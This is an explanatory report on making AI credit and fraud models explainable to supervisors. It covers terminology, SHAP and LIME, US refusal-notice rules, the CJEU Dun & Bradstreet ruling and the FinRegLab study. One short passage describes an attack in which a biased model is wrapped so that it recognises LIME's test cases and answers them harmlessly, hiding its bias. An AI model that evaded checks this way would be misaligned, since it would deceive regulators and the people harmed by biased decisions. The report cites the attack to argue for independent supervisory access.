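# How AI systems are made explainable to regulators and supervisors

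## What it means to explain an AI system to a supervisor

Explaining an AI system to a supervisor means giving a public authority enough information to judge how the system works and why it produced its results. A supervisor here is any authority that oversees the makers or users of AI, such as a bank examiner, a data protection office or an agency that certifies aircraft. Many of the systems they oversee learn their rules from data and can be too complicated for anyone, including their developers, to follow from start to finish. Companies therefore have to supply more than the model itself, and supervisors have to decide whether what they receive is good enough.

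What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The applicant has a short credit history, has used most of the credit available on her cards, was once late with a payment and has recently applied to several other lenders. She wants to know which of these counted against her, whether the bank had her details right, and what she could change. The bank's validator, who checks models independently of their developers, is more interested in the model than in her, and asks whether its assumptions are sound, what drives its scores across all applicants, and how it would behave if interest rates rose above any level in its data. The supervisor may ask any of these questions. It may also ask who at the bank approved the model, whether refusals unlawfully discriminate against one group, and whether the bank can show what its system did on the day of the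 refusal.

Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, sorted the questions people ask about a model into five types, using as their example a model that predicts default from data on six million UK mortgages. A customer asks about one case. A manager asks what drives the model's predictions in general, and how it differs from the simpler model it would replace. A manager or a regulator may also ask how the model works internally, and how it will behave on new kinds of data. Jung and Bracke thought the last question was the hardest to answer fully.

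### Two words that official bodies use in opposite senses

The vocabulary itself causes confusion. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a person, such as why it refused a loan. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it got from the loan application to the refusal.

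The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms nearly the other way round. In *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risks, transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how a system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means to the user. The reasoning behind these definitions comes from psychology. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the example of a car whose "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

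The reversal is not exact, since NIST's "why" includes what an output means for the person who must act on it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues leave out. But it is large enough that a bank told to "make the model explainable" could reasonably send a list of reasons for its refusals to an official who wanted an account of how the model works. From here on, this report uses the two words as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do.

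### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

For some models the distinction hardly matters. A scorecard adds points for factors such as ten years of credit history and subtracts them for others, such as a late payment. Anyone can add up an applicant's points, compare the total with the pass mark and see where she lost them. Scorecards and short decision trees are inherently interpretable models, meaning that a person can read them directly and so can also explain their output. Such models remain in wide use. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisors. One bank described a mortgage model with about ten variables and a simple statistical formula, which its staff did not consider any harder to explain than earlier systems.

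The fraud-detection system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) combines 250 decision trees, each up to six levels deep, and uses 87 inputs. A reader could follow any one tree, but each can have 64 end points, so the system may have as many as 16,000, and every score adds up the results of all 250 trees. Neural networks are even less like a scorecard. Their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, interact in non-linear ways, so there is usually no single number for "late payments" that a reader could look up. GPT-3, an early large language model, had 175 billion parameters. Secrecy makes such models harder to explain, but publishing the parameters does not solve the problem, because there are so many and they interact. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that language models also pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce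 different answers.

Complexity also makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. In Jung and Bracke's mortgage example, the simple model relates interest rates to default risk by a straight line, so a reader can extend the line to see what the model would predict at a rate of 10%, which is outside the range of the data. The machine-learning model has no such line, so the reader has to test it at that rate.

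When people cannot interpret a model directly, developers use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output after the model has produced it. Many of these methods do not need access to the model's internals, because they change the inputs and record how the output changes. Feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered the output. The widely used SHAP method bases these scores on Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income that would have led a lender to approve a loan.

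Researchers disagree about whether developers need opaque models. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that some see a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Others, notably the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, deny that this trade-off is general. Rudin argues that developers should avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate. Her position has an appeal for supervisors because a readable model is its own explanation. With a post hoc method, they have to check both the model and a separate explanation, which may misdescribe the model.

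### One output or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single output (a local explanation) or the model's behaviour in general (a global explanation). The applicant needs a local explanation, while validators and supervisors more often need a global one because they oversee thousands of loans. A supervisor who investigates the applicant's complaint will need both.

An inherently interpretable model explains both its general behavior and its individual decisions. Its weights apply to everyone, and putting one applicant's details through them explains her score. With opaque models, analysts often build the general picture from individual cases. Jung and Bracke averaged the drivers behind thousands of individual predictions and found that the age of the mortgage mattered most in both their complex model and a simple one. But averages can hide differences between applicants. If a higher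 income lowers the predicted risk for most applicants and raises it for a few, the average will show only a mild benefit. Phillips and colleagues describe plots that avoid this problem by drawing a separate curve for each person. A supervisor looking for discrimination would want the separate curves, or at least averages by group.

### Logs, documentation and explanation methods

Companies supply much more than post hoc explanations, including logs, which are time-stamped records of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. For the refused loan, a good log would include the time, the model version, the input values, the score, the pass mark and any action by a loan officer. A supervisor can use these details to reconstruct what happened, an ability called traceability. If the applicant's card balance reached the model with an extra digit, the error will appear in the log, but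 the log will not show why the inputs led to that score.

Technical documentation describes a system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits. A supervisor reads it to learn how the developer built the system, including which past borrowers supplied the data, how well the model predicted default in tests, and which applicants it should not be used for. The developer writes most of it before any particular refusal. Explanation methods, the attributions and counterfactuals described in the previous paragraphs, address why the model produced a particular output.

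People inside one company can need different parts of this material. For the fraud-detection system with its 250 trees, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* assigns tamper-evident logs to compliance officers and regulators, who must reconstruct how a payment came to be blocked. The analysts who review flagged payments need to see quickly which features caused the flag.

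Companies and supervisors do not always agree on what information is relevant to explaining an AI system. Kuiper and colleagues listed ten types of information that could support an explanation. Two concern the particular outcome: its reasons, and the data behind it. The other eight concern how the bank built, tested and runs the system, including the names of the people accountable for it. The supervisors wanted all ten for consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering detection. For money laundering, one bank thought four of the ten were relevant to a supervisor, while another accepted nearly all of them. Many of the bank staff, especially the developers, took "explainable AI" to mean tools such as SHAP. A bank with that view could answer every question about its model and still not provide most of the information the supervisor wants. Kuiper and colleagues suggest separating the explainability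 of the model from that of the wider system, which includes the people and procedures around it. Their evidence is thin, as it comes from 21 employees in one country, and some of the gap may exist because bank staff knew the law less well than the supervisors did.

### Five questions to ask of an explanation

A supervisor needs to know whether an explanation matches the model, whether it is stable and complete, whether its reader can understand it, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

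The match between explanation and model is called fidelity, or faithfulness. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since an explanation can correctly describe how a model came to refuse a good borrower. Fidelity is hard to measure because different tests can give conflicting results. One common test removes the inputs that the explanation names and checks that the score changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks that the score stays roughly the same. If either of two late payments would have been enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only one of them fails the first test and passes the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a developer or auditor has to justify the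 choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

Their worked example fits the applicant above. Suppose her short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to the model's risk score, but only in combination, while the late payment adds 3 and the recent applications add 2.5. A Shapley attribution splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first pair, so a notice with room for two reasons will list the late payment and the applications. But correcting the card figure alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If that figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would reveal this, but it fails in other cases. When either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no effect to either.

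Stability means that identical inputs should receive identical explanations and that small changes in the input should not greatly change the explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of research on evaluating explanations, lists these as separate properties. LIME has trouble with both because it works from randomly altered copies of the case. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. The scores are judgements based on the literature, so they support only a rough ranking. Stability is also not always desirable. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants differently because one falls just past a cut-off, a faithful explanation has to differ too.

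An explanation is complete when it includes everything that affected the output. Short explanations rarely do, and even a complete explanation of the model may not fully explain the decision. In lending, for example, an attribution showing how much each input contributed to an applicant's score leaves out the bank's choice of pass mark and the loan officer's ability to overrule the result.

The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. Researchers test understanding by showing people an explanation and asking them to predict what the model will do. In one study of house-price models that Phillips and colleagues discuss, people predicted the model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller display was too much to take in. The right amount of detail depends on the reader, so Broniatowski would have designers ask "explainable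 or interpretable for whom?" *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, warns that an explanation people find plausible need not be faithful to the model. When an explanation looks odd, the reader cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or has correctly exposed a flaw in the model.

Supervisors also need a way to check explanations independently. Engineers design most explanation tools for their own use, to find and fix faults. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, argues that accountability suffers when only developers use these tools, because the developer then produces the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about it. Both honest mistakes and deceit can go undetected as a result. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer wraps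 a biased model in code that recognises the artificial test cases generated by LIME, an explanation tool. The wrapped model gives harmless answers to those cases and biased answers to real applicants, so the explanation doesn't reveal the bias. A supervisor who sees only the explanation has little chance of noticing. One who can run tests on real cases has a better chance, and one with internal access, meaning permission to inspect the code, the parameters or the model's internal activity, could find the wrapper. Sometimes even the company using the AI lacks that access. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it relied on other companies' models.

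### How much explanation is enough

Few explanations will do well on all five counts, and most will meet them only to a degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that supervisors deciding whether a model is explainable will often answer "yes, to a certain extent", with a threshold that depends on the context and the assessor. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, staff of the FCA and the Bank of England similarly argued for "sufficient interpretability", a balance between the benefits of machine learning and the need to make sense of its results. That balance may shift with the use and the person asking. Research does not provide a fixed threshold either. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and reported no consensus on which to use.

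What supervisors accept depends heavily on what the model is used for. For money-laundering detection, one of the Dutch supervisors in Kuiper and colleagues' study allowed any type of model that the bank could explain, and judged case by case whether the explanation was sufficient. For the credit-risk models behind a bank's capital requirements, the rules were so restrictive that banks mostly used simple statistical formulas. Case-by-case judgement is suitable when uses differ this much, but it makes planning difficult. Kuiper and colleagues suspected a stalemate in lending and credit risk, in which banks held back complex models because they did not know what supervisors would accept, and supervisors were waiting to see such models in use before telling them.

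## Credit scoring: giving the reasons for a refused loan

Lenders in the United States have had to give applicants the reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and enforces it alongside other federal agencies and the states. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) identifies two purposes of the duty, based on the Act's history and court rulings. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct the lender's mistake.

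The notice goes to the applicant, but supervisors enforce the duty to give reasons, so they have to judge whether the stated reasons are the ones the lender's model used.

### What a refusal notice must contain

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must be in writing and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender cannot simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. But a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

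The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on that section, does not require a particular number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time. It must also disclose any principal reason that seems to her unrelated to repaying a loan, such as the age of her car.

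Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement, and the reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but fails the officer's review, the lender must give the officer's reasons, not an analysis of her score. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender also cannot just copy out the factors that lowered her credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose those factors when it has used such a score, but the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons behind the lender's own decision.

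For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to select the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose she gets 15 points for her card use and 10 for her payment record. If all applicants average 40 and 30, she is 25 points behind on card use and 20 behind on payments, so card use comes first. If applicants at or slightly above the pass mark average 30 and 28, she is 15 behind on card use and 18 behind on payments, so payments come first. The bureau accepts either method, and any other that gives results substantially similar to those of either one.

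### From a score to a list of reasons

These methods require each factor to have its own points. A model made of several hundred decision trees has none, so the lender has to calculate each factor's share of the result afterwards, usually with Shapley values.

Imagine giving the model the applicant's details one at a time. Before it has any of them, its best prediction is the average for some comparison group. Each new detail moves the prediction up or down until it reaches her actual score. The size of each move depends on what the model already had, because two faults together may be worse than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each detail's move over every possible order:

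φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from members of the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in this average when input i is added to S. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the group's average.

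An invented example with two inputs shows the arithmetic. An applicant has heavy card use and several missed payments, and the model estimates her risk of default at 22%. For simplicity, the comparison group is a single average applicant, whose estimated risk is 10%. If only the average applicant's card use is changed to match hers, the estimate is 14%. If only the missed payments are changed, it is 15%.

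The two faults can be added in either order. If card use comes first, it raises the risk by 4 percentage points, from 10% to 14%, and the missed payments then raise it by 8, to 22%. If the missed payments come first, they add 5 points and card use then adds 7. Card use contributes 5.5 points, the average of 4 and 7, and the missed payments contribute 6.5, the average of 8 and 5. The total is 12 points, the gap between 10% and 22%. Taken separately, the two faults would add only 9 points. The other 3 arise because the applicant has both, and the formula splits them equally.

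On this calculation the missed payments are the main reason. But the lender could instead compare her with the average approved applicant, whose predicted risk is 6%, and the result would be different.

| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for the comparison person | 10% | 6% |
| Risk with her card use alone | 14% | 13% |
| Risk with her missed payments alone | 15% | 9% |
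| Risk with both | 22% | 22% |
| Contribution of card use | 5.5 points | 10 points |
| Contribution of missed payments | 6.5 points | 6 points |

Card use now adds 7 points if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, an average of 10. The missed payments add 3 or 9, an average of 6. Card use is now the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. This could happen if approved applicants use little of their available credit and the model treats missed payments as less serious in people with low card use. Her card use then stands out more against this group, and her missed payments matter less.

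Both sets of figures are correct. The first shows why she looks riskier than a typical applicant, and the second why she looks riskier than a typical approved applicant. A refused applicant is arguably more interested in the second. However, the CFPB's commentary describes comparisons with two groups, all applicants and those at or just above the pass mark. Approved applicants as a whole are a different group, because they include many very safe borrowers far above the pass mark. A lender that used them would need to show that its reasons were substantially similar to those that one of the two described methods would produce.

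With only two inputs, the notice would probably include both reasons, and their order would make little difference. But when there are 50 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of group can determine whether a factor appears. A supervisor reviewing a lender's notices therefore needs to know which group the lender used and whether it used the same one for every applicant.

For an ordinary scorecard, the Shapley calculation gives the same result as the commentary's method. The points add up, so the order does not matter, and each factor's contribution is the difference between the applicant's points and the group's average. Lenders that use Shapley values are in this sense extending an accepted method to models in which factors interact. They then face choices that a scorecard does not require. One is how to limit the computation, since 20 inputs form more than a million sets. Software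 therefore works from a sample of the orders, or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. Another is which values to use for the inputs left out of a set. Combining one person's card use with another person's credit history can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as someone who has no credit cards and has used 90% of her card limit. The model will still return a prediction for her, but it may mean very little.

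The lender then has to turn the contributions into a notice. It discards the inputs that lowered her risk, adds together those that describe the same thing, ranks the totals, and puts the largest into words. Adding inputs together can change the ranking. Suppose a model has three separate inputs for late payments, covering the last six months, the last year and the last two years, and each contributes 3 points, while card use contributes 5. Card use comes first if the inputs are ranked separately, but late payments come first, with 9 points, if the lender combines them.

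### Two other methods: LIME and counterfactuals

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to those scores, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. Copies closer to the original data count more in the fit. The formula's weights serve as the explanation.

A simplified version of LIME can be applied to the same example. Her actual case and the three made by replacing one or both of her details with the average applicant's have risks of 22%, 15%, 14% and 10%. Suppose her actual case gets full weight, the cases with one change get half, and the case with two changes gets a quarter. The best-fitting formula then gives 6 points to card use and 7 to missed payments. This is the same order as with Shapley values, but the figures add up to 13 points, while the actual gap between her and the average applicant is 12. If the weight falls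 more steeply as the altered cases become less like hers, the figures move towards 7 and 8. The analyst chooses the weighting, so two analysts can get different numbers from the same model and the same applicant. LIME also generates its copies at random, which adds further variation.

A counterfactual explanation depends on the lender's cutoff for predicted risk, which the other two methods don't use. If the lender refuses anyone above 16%, average card use would have been enough for approval, because it would have lowered her risk to 15%. An average payment record would also have been enough, lowering it to 14%. If the cutoff were 14.5%, only the average payment record would have been enough on its own, and if it were 12%, she would have needed both.

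Counterfactuals also show what the applicant can do about the decision. She can pay down her card balances, perhaps within months, but she cannot undo missed payments. With a limit of 16%, it may therefore be most useful to tell her about her cards, even though the Shapley values (against the average applicant) and LIME both rank her missed payments higher. Górski (2026) makes the same distinction in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, using an applicant whose age counted against him. He cannot become younger, but he may be able to cancel some credit cards. However, Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, so a US lender that offered this kind of advice would still have to disclose the missed payments if they were one of those reasons.

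None of these calculations proves that its result matches what the model does. The FinRegLab study, covered in the next section, tested for this match on credit models.

### The US guidance on complex models and its withdrawal

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The duty applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

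In a note to the circular, the bureau pointed out that post hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, and wrote that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Taken strictly, this would rule out some models. But the bureau did not describe how a lender should validate an explanation or how close an approximation had to be, so a lender that used Shapley values had very little guidance on how to show that it had met the requirement.

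The bureau addressed the wording of notices the next year. Its sample forms include a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the list when the real one was missing. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes her profession indicates her future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

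The CFPB linked this to the rule that lenders need not explain how a factor counted. An applicant who is told only a factor's name, and not its role, depends heavily on that name being precise. This limits how far a lender can combine its model's inputs when giving reasons. The lender can group three measures of late payment, but a single heading for everything the model has learned from someone's shopping would hide the reason from the applicant.

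The CFPB withdrew both circulars, together with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which took effect on 12 May 2025. The bureau gave three reasons. It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was cutting back its own enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. It also did not think that anyone had relied on the documents in a way that required it to keep them. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the guidance. In the meantime, it did not intend to prioritise enforcement against companies that did not follow the withdrawn guidance.

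The withdrawal did not change the law. The bureau had described its circulars as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and much of their content came from other sources. For example, the warning against ticking the closest reason comes from an appendix to Regulation B, and the requirement that reasons be accurate comes from the official commentary. Lenders and supervisors lost the bureau's explicit application of those rules to opaque models, its note on validating post hoc explanations, and its examples. Regulation B still has no exemption for a lender that says its model is too complex to explain, but that lender now has less reason to expect the bureau to challenge it.

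The bureau then changed Regulation B itself but left intact the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. It published the new rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The rule ends liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, where a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, includes the section on refusal notices among the parts that the bureau left alone in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The wording of the official commentary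 on reasons is also unchanged.

The rule may still reduce what supervisors can do with the reasons. Suppose a lender's notices show that it often refuses people because of the type of shop they use, and that this affects one ethnic group far more than others. The old Regulation B let a supervisor treat this as possible discrimination even if the lender had intended none, but the new version would require the supervisor to show that the lender designed or applied the factor as a deliberate stand-in for ethnicity. Cooley notes that state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact, so other authorities could use the reasons. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has asked a federal court to strike the rule down.

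### The European right to an explanation

EU law addresses the same problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

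An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a plan costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. That court found that CK could not have understood how the company had reached her score, because it had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

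CK won, but she still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

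The information CK received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts, and asked the CJEU how much information a person in her position could demand.

The CJEU ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to obtain and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the process would meet this standard. The court reasoned that people cannot properly use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and put their own point of view unless they understand the reasons for it. The company also cannot use the complexity of its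 system as an excuse for giving no explanation.

Under the judgment, the Vienna court could accept as sufficient, for example, an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the invented applicant that it refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 16%, that hers was 22%, and that average card use would have lowered it to 15%. She could understand this without knowing about Shapley values, and would know what to challenge if the card figure was wrong.

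But a short explanation is harder to verify. "Equal weighting" was concise and easy to understand, but it may have been false. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, but it did say that if the operator had acted on a different credit profile from the one CK saw, she was entitled to see the real one. If the two results differed, the company also had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

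### Who gets to see a trade secret

The company claimed secrecy, and Austrian law generally gave people no right of access if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot rule out access in advance like this, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must therefore give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

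Under the judgment, the authority or court has to apply the principle of proportionality and restrict access no more than the protection of the secret requires. It may order full or partial disclosure. Wherever possible, it should choose a form of disclosure that protects the secret, and it should not leave the applicant with no information at all. The staff of data protection authorities also have a legal duty of professional secrecy, which reduces the risk to the company of handing over its formula.

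In a case like CK's, an authority could use the formula and her data to recalculate the score, confirm that the refusal was based on it, and compare the result with the explanation she received. It could then show her the main factors and their effects while keeping the exact weights secret. The CJEU's ruling makes these steps possible but does not require them. They would provide an independent check that an applicant cannot carry out herself, but they would also require expertise, as the Vienna court had to appoint a specialist even to say what the company should disclose. According to Górski, courts in several EU countries had already reached a similar compromise on disclosure, generally allowing people to learn which categories of data and which main factors a company used while protecting its source code and exact parameters.

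The European right to an explanation is in some ways narrower than the American one. A US lender must give or offer its reasons after every refusal, including refusals by a loan officer. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the CJEU has interpreted this broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Górski points out that the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive goes further, because it grants a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data.

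EU law requires more detail than US law. A US lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating, while a European company has to explain how it used the person's data to reach the result. CK's case shows that the EU duty also extends to the scoring company itself, whereas Regulation B places the duty on the lender. A European applicant who persists may get a fuller answer than an American one, but may also wait longer for it. CK had been in dispute with the company for more than five years by the time of the judgment, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

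### Do applicants need an explanation or a justification?

Górski argues that technical explanations do little for consumers even when they are available. They suit the developers who created the methods, but a refused applicant needs a reason she can understand, dispute or act on. A list of weights may satisfy the law on paper without giving her such a reason, an outcome he calls "regulatory fiction".

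Górski's argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may reach a decision partly through intuition or mood, but the written judgment must set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. It need not describe what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert witness also cannot just report that the expert decided the case. Górski argues that a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and show why they lead to a refusal. He finds some support in European guidelines on automated decisions, under which a company should explain why it considers each category of data relevant.

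The evidence for his claim about users is limited. He cites his own earlier studies, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. In one study, the tools marked the passages of a text that mattered most to an AI classifier, which is very different from telling a borrower that her card balance was too high. The studies give good reason to doubt that raw output helps people outside the field, but they do not show that borrowers would fail to understand a short list of reasons, or a counterfactual, that a lender had derived from that output.

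Another serious objection to relying on justification is that a lender can write a convincing one after the decision that has little to do with what its model did. It might cite a modest income, a sensible and lawful ground, when the model had based its score on the applicant's profession or the shops she used. She would find the explanation easy to follow and might accept it, but raising her income would not get her the loan. The explanation would also mislead anyone looking for discrimination. Both legal systems guard against this. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the CFPB's commentary requires the actual reasons even when they make little sense to the applicant.

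The comparison with judges only partly holds for credit scoring. People accept a judge's written reasons partly because they cannot inspect the thinking behind them, and partly because a higher court can review them. A lender can rerun its model, change one input at a time and record how the output changes, so it is harder to justify accepting an explanation that nobody has checked against the model.

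Górski would keep technical explanation and base the justification on it. He suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to keep it from inventing things. The remaining disagreement is about what the applicant should receive, and here he has a point against the American rules. A lender that refuses someone because her car is old can comply with Regulation B by writing "age of automobile", without saying why an old car makes her a worse risk. A supervisor may well want to know why, but can only ask if the notice has given the real reason.

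## Testing explanation tools on credit models: the FinRegLab study

Lenders that use Shapley values or LIME to find the reasons for a refusal need evidence that those reasons match how their models work. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school to test tools that lenders could buy or download. The first version of the study dates from April 2022 and the updated one from July 2023, according to FinRegLab's December 2023 summary, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, which says the findings suggest "cautious optimism". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) gives the updated results. They are now partly out of date because they describe the tools of 2022 and 2023 and credit records from 2009 to 2017.

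### The missing answer key

If one tool attributes a credit refusal to card use and another attributes it to missed payments, there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against, because the model is opaque.

Researchers can get round this in two ways. They can alter the factors that a tool names and see whether the model's output changes, or they can build test data whose true drivers they know, as Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2025) do. For example, a researcher might invent 100,000 borrowers whose defaults depend on card use and missed payments but not on length of residence, train a model on them, and give a lower score to any tool that names length of residence.

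Both approaches have weaknesses. As with Shapley values, changing several inputs at once can produce a person who could not exist. In one of their tests, Blattner and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing each altered applicant with the most similar real one, but the matches were too poor to use. With invented data, the researcher knows what drives the defaults, but this may differ from what drives the model's predictions. If long-standing residents happened to miss fewer payments, the model might rely on length of residence after all, and the test would mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting this.

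The FinRegLab study used real data and the first approach. It could therefore compare the tools with one another and with factors picked at random, but it could not show that any tool had found the most important factors.

### The data, the models and the tools

The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The team used half the records to build the models and half to test them. The models predicted whether an applicant would fall seriously behind on a credit card or go bankrupt within two years of opening the new account. The default rate was about 15%.

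The team built four models. Two "simple" ones used 44 inputs: a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Two "complex" ones used all 652 inputs: a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. Four companies contributed six more models.

The complex models were more accurate. When comparing an applicant who defaulted with one who did not, the XGBoost model rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. This does not settle whether lenders need opaque models, because the team spent less time choosing and refining inputs than a lender would and did not assess the value of inherently interpretable models.

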